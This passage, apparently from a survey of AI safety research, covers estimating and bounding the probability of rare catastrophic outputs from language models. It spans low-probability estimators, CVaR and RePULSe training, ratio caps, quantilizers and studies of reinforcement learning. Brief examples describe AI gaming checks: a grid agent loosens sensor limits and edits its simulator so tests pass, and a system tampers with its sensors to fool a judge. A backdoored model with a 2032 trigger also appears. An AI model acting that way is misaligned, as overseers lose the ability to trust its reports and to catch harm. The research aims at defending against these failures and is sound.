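- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each input token raises the target's logit, and then draws the most helpful tokens more often. It still chooses the token at each position independently.
- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. It can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

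The other two use *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits on random inputs and calculates the probability of the rare event from that distribution:

- *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and estimates how often the gap would close.
- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs.

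The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better. The best constant estimate stands in for plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average, but even it was imprecise, since a loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or four times too low. QLD's loss was 32% below the constant's for the smallest model but only 18% below for the largest. Results also varied greatly between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for the letter template and 2.30 for capitalised code tokens, and QLD was barely better than the constant for hexadecimal strings.

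### How Quadratic Logit Decomposition works

QLD takes five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its final activation on each, a list of 512 numbers that determines every logit.
2. Transform these numbers so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. This step is called *whitening*.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the target token win. If the activations followed a normal distribution, this would be the likeliest activation that produces the target.
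4. Split each recorded activation into a part *a* along the direction of that vector and a remainder *b*.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b*, and return the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

With 65,536 runs there are about 4.3 billion combinations. The algorithm doesn't have to check each one, because for any given *b*, the values of *a* that make the target win form a single interval. Once it has sorted the values of *a*, it can quickly count how many fall in that interval.

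Suppose the target wins only if *a* is unusually large and *b* is unusual in some other way, and each condition holds for one input in 10,000. The 65,536 runs will include six or seven cases of each condition, but probably none of both together. Recombining the parts gives about 43 winning combinations out of 4.3 billion, for an estimate of 10⁻⁸. The estimate is correct if the two conditions are independent. But if a large *a* makes the second condition 100 times more likely, the true probability is 10⁻⁶ and the estimate is 100 times too low.

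Whitening makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they may still be dependent in the extremes. With many more samples, QLD improved but levelled off at a higher loss than the importance-sampling methods. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption, because more samples should remove the other main source of error.

The other source of error is an uneven split. In an idealised case where both parts contribute equally to an event with probability 10⁻⁸, QLD needs about 10,000 runs. But if only *a* matters, recombining the parts doesn't help, and QLD needs about 100 million runs, as many as plain sampling.

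### Scores without the fitted curve

Fitting a curve to the estimates requires true probabilities, which nobody has in a real application. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore uses a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The paper compares the earlier methods with a new one, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), on the same models and distributions.

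GA-AMLS draws a population of activations from a fitted distribution and scores each by how close the model is to outputting the target token. It discards activations that score below a threshold, replaces them with copies of the rest, and changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the model outputs the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If half are kept each time and the model outputs the target after 30 rounds, the estimate is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion.

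Without the fitted curve, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates had roughly equal penalties, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates had a much larger penalty, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate. Importance sampling's lead in the original experiment therefore depended partly on a correction that real users could not make.

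Overestimating the probability of a rare catastrophe is usually safer than underestimating it. QLD tends to overestimate, but neither it nor GA-AMLS guarantees an upper bound. The distribution that GA-AMLS fits can be wrong in the tail, as it was for some hexadecimal inputs, and the method may count activations that no real input produces. Comparisons for the rarest tokens are also noisy, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its "true" probability a relative standard error of 48%.

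### The matching sampling principle

QLD uses only the last layer and makes a simple assumption about it. The centre hopes to find estimators that use the whole network's structure. In a talk, Hilton presented this hope as the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a mechanistic algorithm can estimate it at least as well.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a more exact version of the principle. Averaging N random runs of a network takes N times as long as one run and has an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. The principle is that every network has an *explanation* that lets some mechanistic estimator match that accuracy in about the same time. The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of parameters, and people need not be able to understand it.

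"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure and cannot assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose it runs a network on 100 inputs, gets an output of 1 each time, and finds nothing in the structure to suggest that other inputs also produce 1. If its default estimate for untested inputs is 0, it must count only those 100 inputs as producing 1, whereas a sampling method would infer that nearly all inputs produce 1.

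The conjecture rests on the idea that a network's behaviour mixes structure and apparent randomness. If the network's average output differs from a simple estimate by more than chance allows, some structure must be responsible, and an explanation could identify it. But an explanation could also just give the average, without identifying any structure. To prevent this, the exact version requires the estimator to predict the answers to randomly chosen questions about the network, using the same explanation for all of them.

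The explanation may be hard to find. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor that nobody can detect efficiently unless someone points it out. A stronger version of the conjecture is that an algorithm could build the explanation during training, using about as much computation again as the training itself.

An estimator has to do much better than sampling to be useful for rare events. If harm has a probability of 10⁻⁹, the average of a million runs has an expected squared error of 10⁻¹⁵. Always answering zero does better, with a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. The centre expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain so much structure, but this is a further conjecture.

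### Results for random networks

The centre's main result of 2026 is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which studies untrained multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Multilayer perceptrons are simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each number.

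The method passes an approximate distribution through the network, layer by layer, without running the network on any input. The simplest version would treat the activations in each layer as normally distributed and calculate their means and covariances from those of the previous layer. This can give very inaccurate probabilities for rare events. For example, if an activation is standard normal and the next step replaces negative values with zero, a normal distribution with the resulting mean and variance gives a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a value above 4, but the true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The method therefore also tracks the most important departures from a normal distribution.

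Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for a fixed depth, the method's theoretical advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. In tests with four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although the unoptimised code often took longer to run. The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much computation as N samples require, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. For a million samples, that is a probability of about one in 100 million.

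The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, where training can make particular complex departures from a normal distribution important. The centre thinks the estimator could use extra advice about which departures to track, and that each training step could update this advice. It compares the result for random networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder. The centre's executive director calls the wider research agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

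### From one token to a catastrophe

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a rare token is a convenient target but a poor model of a catastrophe. If a single token were dangerous, developers could block it. Catastrophic harms are more likely to involve long outputs or plans that interact with the outside world.

In the experiments, each model read unrelated tokens and made a single prediction with no randomness. A coding agent writes thousands of tokens, each of which affects the next, and may run programs and read the results. An estimator would have to account for that entire process, including the programs, and Hilton agrees that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

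It would also need a formal definition of harm. Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. This makes the event precise, but the estimate then includes GPT-4's mistakes, and an activation-based method would have to model GPT-4's internals as well as the coding model's.

A ratio cap requires an upper bound on the base rate, which even a good estimate would not provide. None of these methods has a proven limit on how far it can underestimate the risk in a trained language model.

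### Training on the worst outcomes

Developers can also try to reduce rare failures through training. They can maximise *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes, which a one-in-a-million failure barely affects. With α = 1%, for example, the CVaR of 1,000 outputs is the average of the ten lowest rewards.

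CVaR helps only if harmful outputs score badly. For example, if every program passes the functional tests and a pass scores 1, a reward that can't detect vulnerabilities gives vulnerable programs 1 as well. They score 0 only if the reward detects the vulnerabilities.

| Reward | Share of vulnerable programs | Average reward | CVaR for the worst millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | 1 | 1 |
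| Blind | One in a million | 1 | 1 |
| Blind | All | 1 | 1 |
| Detects vulnerabilities | None | 1 | 1 |
| Detects vulnerabilities | One in a million | 0.999999 | 0 |

When the reward detects vulnerabilities, CVaR turns a difference of one millionth into a difference of 1. When the reward can't detect them, CVaR is 1 at every α, whether none or all of the programs are vulnerable. If 5% of programs fail the tests and score 0, the worst 1% contains only failed programs, so CVaR still gives no reason to remove vulnerable programs that pass. When the reward is misled and gives secure programs low scores, CVaR can increase harm, because those programs are among the worst outcomes and training will try to eliminate them.

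CVaR is also expensive to estimate, because only about one draw in a million falls in the worst millionth.

### Learning to find low-reward outputs

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if the model samples that output, so progress slows as bad outputs become rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to produce bad outputs.

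Let Q be the model in training and U the proxy reward. RePULSe aims to sample from a distribution L that favours low rewards:

L(y) = Q(y)·exp(−c·U(y))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and c controls how strongly L favours low rewards. This is the formula for the KL-penalised optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose one output in a million scores −5 and the rest score 5. With c = 1, bad outputs make up about 2% of L, and with c = 2 they make up 99.8%.

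Sampling from L directly is usually infeasible, so the second model learns to approximate L, and importance weights partly correct for the difference. Zhao and colleagues train this model to cover as many kinds of bad output as possible, because a model that kept producing the same kind would not help reduce the others. The second model keeps learning as Q changes.

Each training step reduces the loss

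−E_Q[U] + λ·E_L[log Q(y)],

with L held fixed during the step. The first term raises the average reward, and the second lowers the probability of the outputs that L favours. The number λ sets the balance between them.

A short calculation clarifies what the second term does. If L contains only outputs that score below some threshold, in proportion to their probabilities under Q, the term has the same gradient as

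λ·log Q(score below the threshold).

RePULSe would then penalise the logarithm of the probability of a low score. Reducing that probability from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from one in ten to one in 100, so the pressure to reduce failures doesn't weaken as they become rare. For the exponential version of L, which Zhao and colleagues used, the corresponding penalty is λ·log E_Q[exp(−c·U)].

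The penalty has no effect under a blind reward. If all programs score 1, L is identical to Q and the penalty is constant, so its gradient is zero.

#### Average reward and bad outputs

In the first experiment, the researchers trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained a word from a list, mostly of swear words. The outputs were short enough for the researchers to calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

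Zhao and colleagues then trained a model with 135 million parameters to write up to 20 tokens, and one with about one billion parameters to write up to 100. An output was bad if the reward model scored it below −5 for the smaller model, where scores typically ranged from about −7 to 7, or below −7 for the larger one, where they typically ranged from about −10 to 10. Some prompts were ordinary and others were adversarial.

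For each method, the researchers compared settings by their share of bad outputs and their average return, meaning reward minus a KL penalty. RePULSe offered better combinations of the two than the alternatives for the larger model, and for the smaller model where bad outputs were rare. Among the best settings, those with fewer bad outputs still had lower average returns. RePULSe achieved these results with half as many updates to the main model, because its second model used half the samples. With a weaker KL penalty, the main model took longer to converge, and RePULSe did much worse than standard methods that updated the main model twice as often.

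RePULSe also appeared to resist attacks better, but this test used only ten prompts. The main tests drew 50,000 outputs from each smaller model and 10,000 from each larger one, too few to measure a rate of one in a million. The reward model defined which outputs were bad, so the experiments could not detect harmful outputs that it scored highly.

### A probability estimate as a training penalty

Wu and Hilton propose training a model to lower its estimated probability of harm. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, developers can add it, or its logarithm, to the training loss. With an importance-sampling estimate, this is essentially adversarial training, because the gradient comes from failures the search has found.

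Like adversarial training, RePULSe needs to find failures, although it searches for bad outputs to given prompts, whereas adversarial training usually searches for prompts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second model may have little to learn from if the model being trained rarely produces bad outputs to begin with. RePULSe may also miss the 2032 trigger if none of its training prompts activates it, because making a harmful output less likely on ordinary prompts need not change what the model does once it detects the year.

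An activation-based penalty could in principle reduce a rare failure before anyone had seen an example of it. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares this with *latent adversarial training*, which also needs no failing input because it searches for changes to a model's activations that cause bad behaviour. The centre has used a mechanistic estimate to train one network to imitate another of a different width. This worked, but not better than ordinary training, and the networks were far simpler than language models.

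Such a penalty could also use a very weak harm judge. In the centre's example, a system guarding a diamond might tamper with its own sensors so skilfully that the judge would notice only one attempt in a trillion. Sampling would almost never produce a detected attempt, but an estimator that could register probabilities that small might still give training something to penalise. If the judge could never detect the tampering, the estimate would be zero and the penalty would have no effect.

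Training a model to reduce an estimated probability of harm can also lower the estimate without making harm less likely. Suppose harm requires two internal conditions, each of which holds independently on one input in 10,000. QLD correctly estimates the probability of harm at 10⁻⁸. Training could then make each condition ten times rarer but cause the two to always occur together. An estimate still based on independence would fall to 10⁻¹⁰, while the true probability would rise to 10⁻⁵. To detect this, developers would need a second estimate that is based on different assumptions and not used in training.

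## What a bound costs in performance

Any limit on the harm probability also limits how far an optimiser can improve on the reference policy. To find how much performance is lost, a developer can start from the level of risk that people will tolerate and work out how much search that level allows.

### From a tolerated risk to a cap

Suppose a company will deliver ten million programs and accepts a 1% chance that any of them is catastrophic. As in the power-grid example, each program may then have a harm probability of 0.01/10⁷, or 10⁻⁹. If the base rate p is 10⁻¹², optimisation may make harmful programs up to 1,000 times more frequent. For M outputs and a total risk of δ, the ratio cap is

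C = δ/(M·p).

Plain sampling takes about 3 × 10¹² clean outputs to show with 95% confidence that p is at most 10⁻¹². In general, the company needs 3·M·C/δ clean tests, which is 300·C for each program it delivers when δ is 1%. If it has run only three million, p could be as high as 10⁻⁶, and at that rate ten million programs from the reference policy would exceed the budget even without optimisation. With a cap of C = 100, three million tests would cover only 100 programs.

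Testing the optimised system directly takes fewer outputs than certifying the reference policy, because three billion clean outputs are enough to certify a rate of 10⁻⁹. But that result no longer applies once the developer changes the reward or retrains the model. A certificate for the reference policy covers every reward and every selector under the cap, so it requires fewer outputs in total after about 1,000 versions.

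The cap can differ between tasks. If the base rate is 10⁻¹² on each task, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 10⁻¹² times the sum of the caps, so the company can divide a total of 10¹⁰ among the tasks. If 99% of tasks need a cap of only 10, they use about 1% of this total, and the remaining 100,000 tasks can each have a cap of about 99,000. This calculation fails if the base rate p is only an average over tasks, because the hard tasks may have a much higher rate than the easy ones.

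### What a cap buys when rewards vary smoothly

If the proxy reward follows a normal distribution under the reference policy, most of the gain comes early. The table gives the expected gain, in standard deviations, above the reference policy's average.

| Cap | Best-of-N | Quantilizer | Harm bound at p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.67 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 10⁻⁹ |
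| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.96 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.95 | 10⁻⁶ |

Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the harm bound 100-fold but adds only about 1.3 standard deviations of reward. Doubling the gain that 100 draws give would take about two million draws. A strict cap on draws therefore gives up little reward in this case.

The gain in true value is smaller than the gain in the proxy. If the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the output with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 is, on average, 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in true value.

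### When useful solutions are rare

Some tasks have no smooth range of quality. A proof is valid or it isn't, and nearly all attempts may fail. Let s be the probability that the reference policy produces a useful solution, meaning one that passes whatever check the developer has. The ratio cap limits useful outputs in the same way as harmful ones, so

Q(useful) ≤ C·s.

To return a useful solution every time, the system needs a cap of at least 1/s, so the bound on harm can't be lower than p/s.

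Sampling from the reference policy until an output passes the check reaches this limit. It takes 1/s draws on average and makes each passing output exactly 1/s times as likely as under the reference policy. If all harmful outputs pass the check, they make up exactly p/s of what the system returns. Best-of-N with N = 1/s finds a useful solution only about 63% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 3/s draws and triples the harm bound.

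These are the figures for p = 10⁻¹² and ten million independent outputs:

| Frequency of useful solutions, s | Average draws | Harm bound per output, p/s | Bound on the chance of any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01% |
| 10⁻² | 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 10⁻³ | Almost 100% |
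| 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 | 100% |

When s equals p, the bound is 1 and places no limit on the probability of harm. However small p is, the bound meets the target of 10⁻⁹ only if useful solutions are at least a billion times as common as harmful ones under the reference policy.

### Better reference policies and repeated training

A better reference policy helps if it raises s by a larger factor than it raises p. If new demonstrations make useful solutions 1,000 times more common and leave p unchanged, the harm bound falls by a factor of 1,000.

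The developer can't get the same benefit by optimising the old reference policy and calling the result a new reference policy. If training under a cap of 1,000 raises s from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, it may also raise p from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, which leaves p/s at 10⁻⁶. To claim a tighter upper bound, the developer needs new evidence about harm in the trained model, such as another round of testing.

The same problem builds up over repeated rounds. If each round has a cap of 10 relative to the previous one, three rounds use up the whole budget in the example and twelve raise the harm bound to 1. Some training methods move the reference policy in this way. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies ProRL, a family of reasoning models whose long training runs include a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. After a reset, the penalty measures only the distance from the latest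 reference.

### A quantilizer as an optimiser with few bits

One objection to quantilizers is that they perform only as well as an optimiser limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output. For q = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits, enough to choose one of 1,024 drafts. If the objection is right, quantilizers add little, since restricting an AI system's output is an old idea that few people find satisfactory.

The argument for the equivalence has two halves. Let n = log₂(1/q), and let the reference policy favour short descriptions, so that a strategy n bits long has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best such strategy has enough probability to fill the top fraction q by itself, so a quantilizer with this q returns either that strategy or one that scores at least as well. Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can list samples from the reference policy. About one sample in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction, so an optimiser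 can specify one by its position in the list, using slightly more than n bits. Both halves are accurate to within a constant number of extra bits, and each extra bit halves q.

This claim about reward is sound for that kind of reference policy, but it doesn't carry over to one that imitates people, which may give short descriptions low probability. Equal reward also doesn't imply equal risk. For example, a harmful instruction might fit into 10 bits but have a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. An optimiser with 10 bits of output could issue it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 would issue it at most about once in a billion outputs. The two have the same guarantee only if the optimiser's bits select from fresh random draws. If the list of samples stays fixed, an optimiser that finds a harmful entry can select it repeatedly.

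The comparison makes it easier to judge how much performance a cap sacrifices. A cap of 1,000 leaves about 10 bits of selection per output. That is far too few to find a plan that differs from ordinary practice in 100 independent two-way choices, all of which must be right, since s is about 10⁻³⁰ for such a plan. But as in the trading example, many small choices add up, and ten million outputs together carry about 100 million bits, enough to encode a 12-megabyte program.

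### How much information a safe reward needs

A developer could avoid limiting search by writing a reward that is safe to maximise. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that writing such a reward would take a prohibitive amount of information when the agent is capable enough. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

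In their model the agent knows how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer's true reward lies between −1 and 1. They compare the agent with two baselines:

- The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. A robot with a random neural network falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless.
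- The *primordial value* is the best average true reward from fully optimising a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A highly capable robot with such a goal might rearrange the world, so this value is much lower.

A performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the *mutual information* between the proxy and the true reward, which is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about it. If the agent's average performance is to reach the threshold, then

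mutual information ≥ D/a.

Here a is the highest *attainability* of any outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the probability, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent can bring it about. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the second's is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that baseline.

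The division by a reflects the need for fallbacks, since any single good outcome the designer describes may turn out to be impossible. If each outcome is attainable in one world in a billion, the reward has to rank about a billion outcomes correctly before one of them is likely to be attainable.

#### The size of the number

With a threshold of 0.5 and a second coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses, *D* is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is far more than anyone would write by hand, but much less than the text developers train large models on.

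Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures. They consider an agent that maintains an enterprise's software, where an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, D is related to the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe one in full. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the second coin would have to land heads with a probability below 2 to the power of −10¹³. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the requirement is prohibitive.

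#### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. It also assumes that rewards are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Theorem 2 relaxes the first assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, the rewards of different cells are independent, and the attainability of a whole cell replaces that of a single outcome.

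Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would hardly reduce the requirement, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same worlds. In the extreme case, where all outcomes in a cell are attainable together or not at all, the bound doesn't change. But it can change greatly if attainability varies within a cell. A cell with a billion outcomes, each independently attainable in one world in a billion, has at least one attainable outcome in 63% of worlds, so dividing by a multiplies the requirement by only 1.6 instead of a billion. Much of the disagreement over safe rewards could be about how well a rule such as "don't disable safety equipment" covers situations that the people who wrote it never imagined.

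The paper's example of such a failure is an agent that runs software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that cause them and changes the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could fix either fault after noticing it, but couldn't list every possible fault in advance.

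#### The case for limited capability

Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, is about weaker optimisation. The agent now maximises λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. As long as some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others, then for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy with at most that much information and a positive λ that let the agent beat the contemporary value.

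Marklund and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed consequentialist reward, avoiding catastrophe requires limits on capability, and that the right limit also produces something valuable. The theorem behind the second claim shows only that such a limit exists. The improvement may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find λ. The catastrophes they study are failures of average performance under full optimisation, so the theorems support restricting search in general but don't bound the probability of one-in-a-billion events.

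### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

How much a cap reduces performance in practice depends on s for the solutions that developers want. Experiments on reinforcement learning (RL) offer indirect evidence by comparing a trained model with its starting model on *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the starting model succeeds within k attempts and a checker can recognise the correct one, best-of-k finds it under a cap of k. A cap would reduce performance substantially if training finds solutions that the starting model almost never writes.

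#### Evidence that most solutions were already within reach

In 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reported that RL-trained models solve more mathematics problems than their starting models when each model has few attempts per problem, but that the starting models catch up and overtake them when each has tens or hundreds of attempts.

Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to thousands of attempts per question. For six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones its starting model did not. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version answered 96% correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved all of them within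 2,048 attempts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) sometimes appears to teach a model to solve new problems when the starting model could have solved them with more attempts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy. Yang then gave the starting models 56 more attempts at each of 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and they solved 87. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and applying known steps more reliably. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, a 2026 study of physics formulas, likewise found that RL rarely leads to correct answers on problems the starting model never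 solves.

A common training method helps explain this pattern. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the method samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, all scores equal the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With groups of 16 and solutions that occur once in a million attempts, only about one group in 60,000 contains a success.

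In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds in which the model first learned from a small number of worked solutions to problems at or beyond the limit of its ability. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. The worked solutions raised s by adding outside information, not through more search. A developer who used the resulting model as a reference policy would have to measure p again.

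#### Evidence of solutions far beyond the starting model

Other experiments find larger changes, mostly on tasks where the starting model is weak. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learns to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts, the RL-trained model solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of coding problems that the starting model failed in every attempt. After a long period of training with almost no reward, the model suddenly reached nearly perfect accuracy.

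Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a symbol puzzle in which they could check every step. The model learned single steps in pretraining, but the harder puzzles were too long to solve one step at a time within the length limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combine several steps into one. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500. The researchers found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits.

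If 1,024 attempts at a puzzle have all failed, s is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. A system would therefore need a cap of at least about 340, and possibly far higher, to solve it reliably. Training can reach reliable success gradually, because each new habit makes the next shortcut more likely to be sampled. A cap measured from the starting model applies to all of those gains combined.

The choice of measure also matters. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), pass@k counts right answers reached through wrong reasoning, and RL helps at every k when the reasoning must also be correct. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a language model gives every answer some probability above zero, so these comparisons can only show what a model finds with a finite amount of computation. A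 model trained with that paper's method solved three problems that neither the starting model nor a conventionally trained one had solved.

#### Long outputs and enormous ratios

Training moves agents that take many steps much further from their starting models. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that agents trained this way beat their starting models at every number of attempts tested. On command-line tasks, the log ratio for the complete record of a successful run reached about 228, meaning the record was around 10⁹⁹ times more likely under the trained model than under the starting model. The individual actions were almost as plausible under the starting model as its own actions. Training improved recovery from errors more than it improved single decisions.

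Changing a small share of tokens is enough to produce ratios of this size. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated text from a starting model but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens, or about 250 in an average response, and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain on 120 competition problems. The replacement was never the starting model's top choice, so the starting model gave it a probability of at most one half, and using it every time at least doubles that probability. Over 250 replacements, the ratio is at least 10⁷⁵.

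Ratios like these rule out any useful cap for the trained models themselves, but they don't prove that good performance requires ratios that large. If the starting model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, sampling until it succeeds makes no text more than 100 times as likely. Much of a trained model's departure from the starting model may be in wording that has little to do with success. A modest cap may also allow part of the gain. Forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement. If the model would have begun that way once in 1,000 responses, forcing it to do so makes no response more than 1,000 times as likely.

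A cap of a few thousand would probably lose few solutions on mathematics problems that the starting model already handles fairly well, if a reliable checker exists. It would reduce performance much more on long agent tasks and wherever training builds new procedures. None of these studies measured a capped system's performance on such tasks.

### Computation, abstention and human help

Under a cap of 1,000, delivering ten million programs by best-of-N takes 10¹⁰ draws. Certifying the base rate takes 300 times as many. This factor is 3/δ, so it doesn't depend on the cap or the number of programs. Training would save most of the draws, since a trained model may solve in one attempt what its starting model solves in 2,000. However, training doesn't enforce an exact cap.

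The cap and the amount of computation are closely related in theory too. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines the *coverage coefficient* as the largest ratio of an output's probability under the best KL-penalised policy to its probability under the reference policy. This is the smallest ratio cap that the best policy satisfies. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs roughly as many samples as the smaller of this coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The number of reward measurements can be far lower than the number of samples.

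Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step can avoid this much computation. If a program requires 20 two-way choices and a checker can confirm each one separately, finding the right program takes about 40 draws instead of a million. But the system still makes that program a million times more likely than the reference policy did, so the harm bound doesn't improve.

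Abstention lets a developer keep a strict cap even when some tasks are too hard to solve reliably under it. The system draws 1,000 programs and returns nothing if none passes. On a task where s is 10⁻⁴, it answers about 10% of the time. As with consensus sampling, the bound applies to each request separately, so repeated requests count towards the same limit on total risk.

Someone may have to do the tasks that the system leaves undone. If it abstains on 5% of ten million tasks and each takes an engineer one hour, that is about 250 years of full-time work. Marklund and colleagues suggest a less demanding use of people, in which the agent keeps updating its reward by asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer then has less to specify in advance, but the paper's theorems don't cover this approach.

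Engineers also write catastrophic programs at some rate. If that rate is one in a million, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the 500,000 programs they take over is 39%, far above the 1% that the company was willing to accept for the whole deployment.
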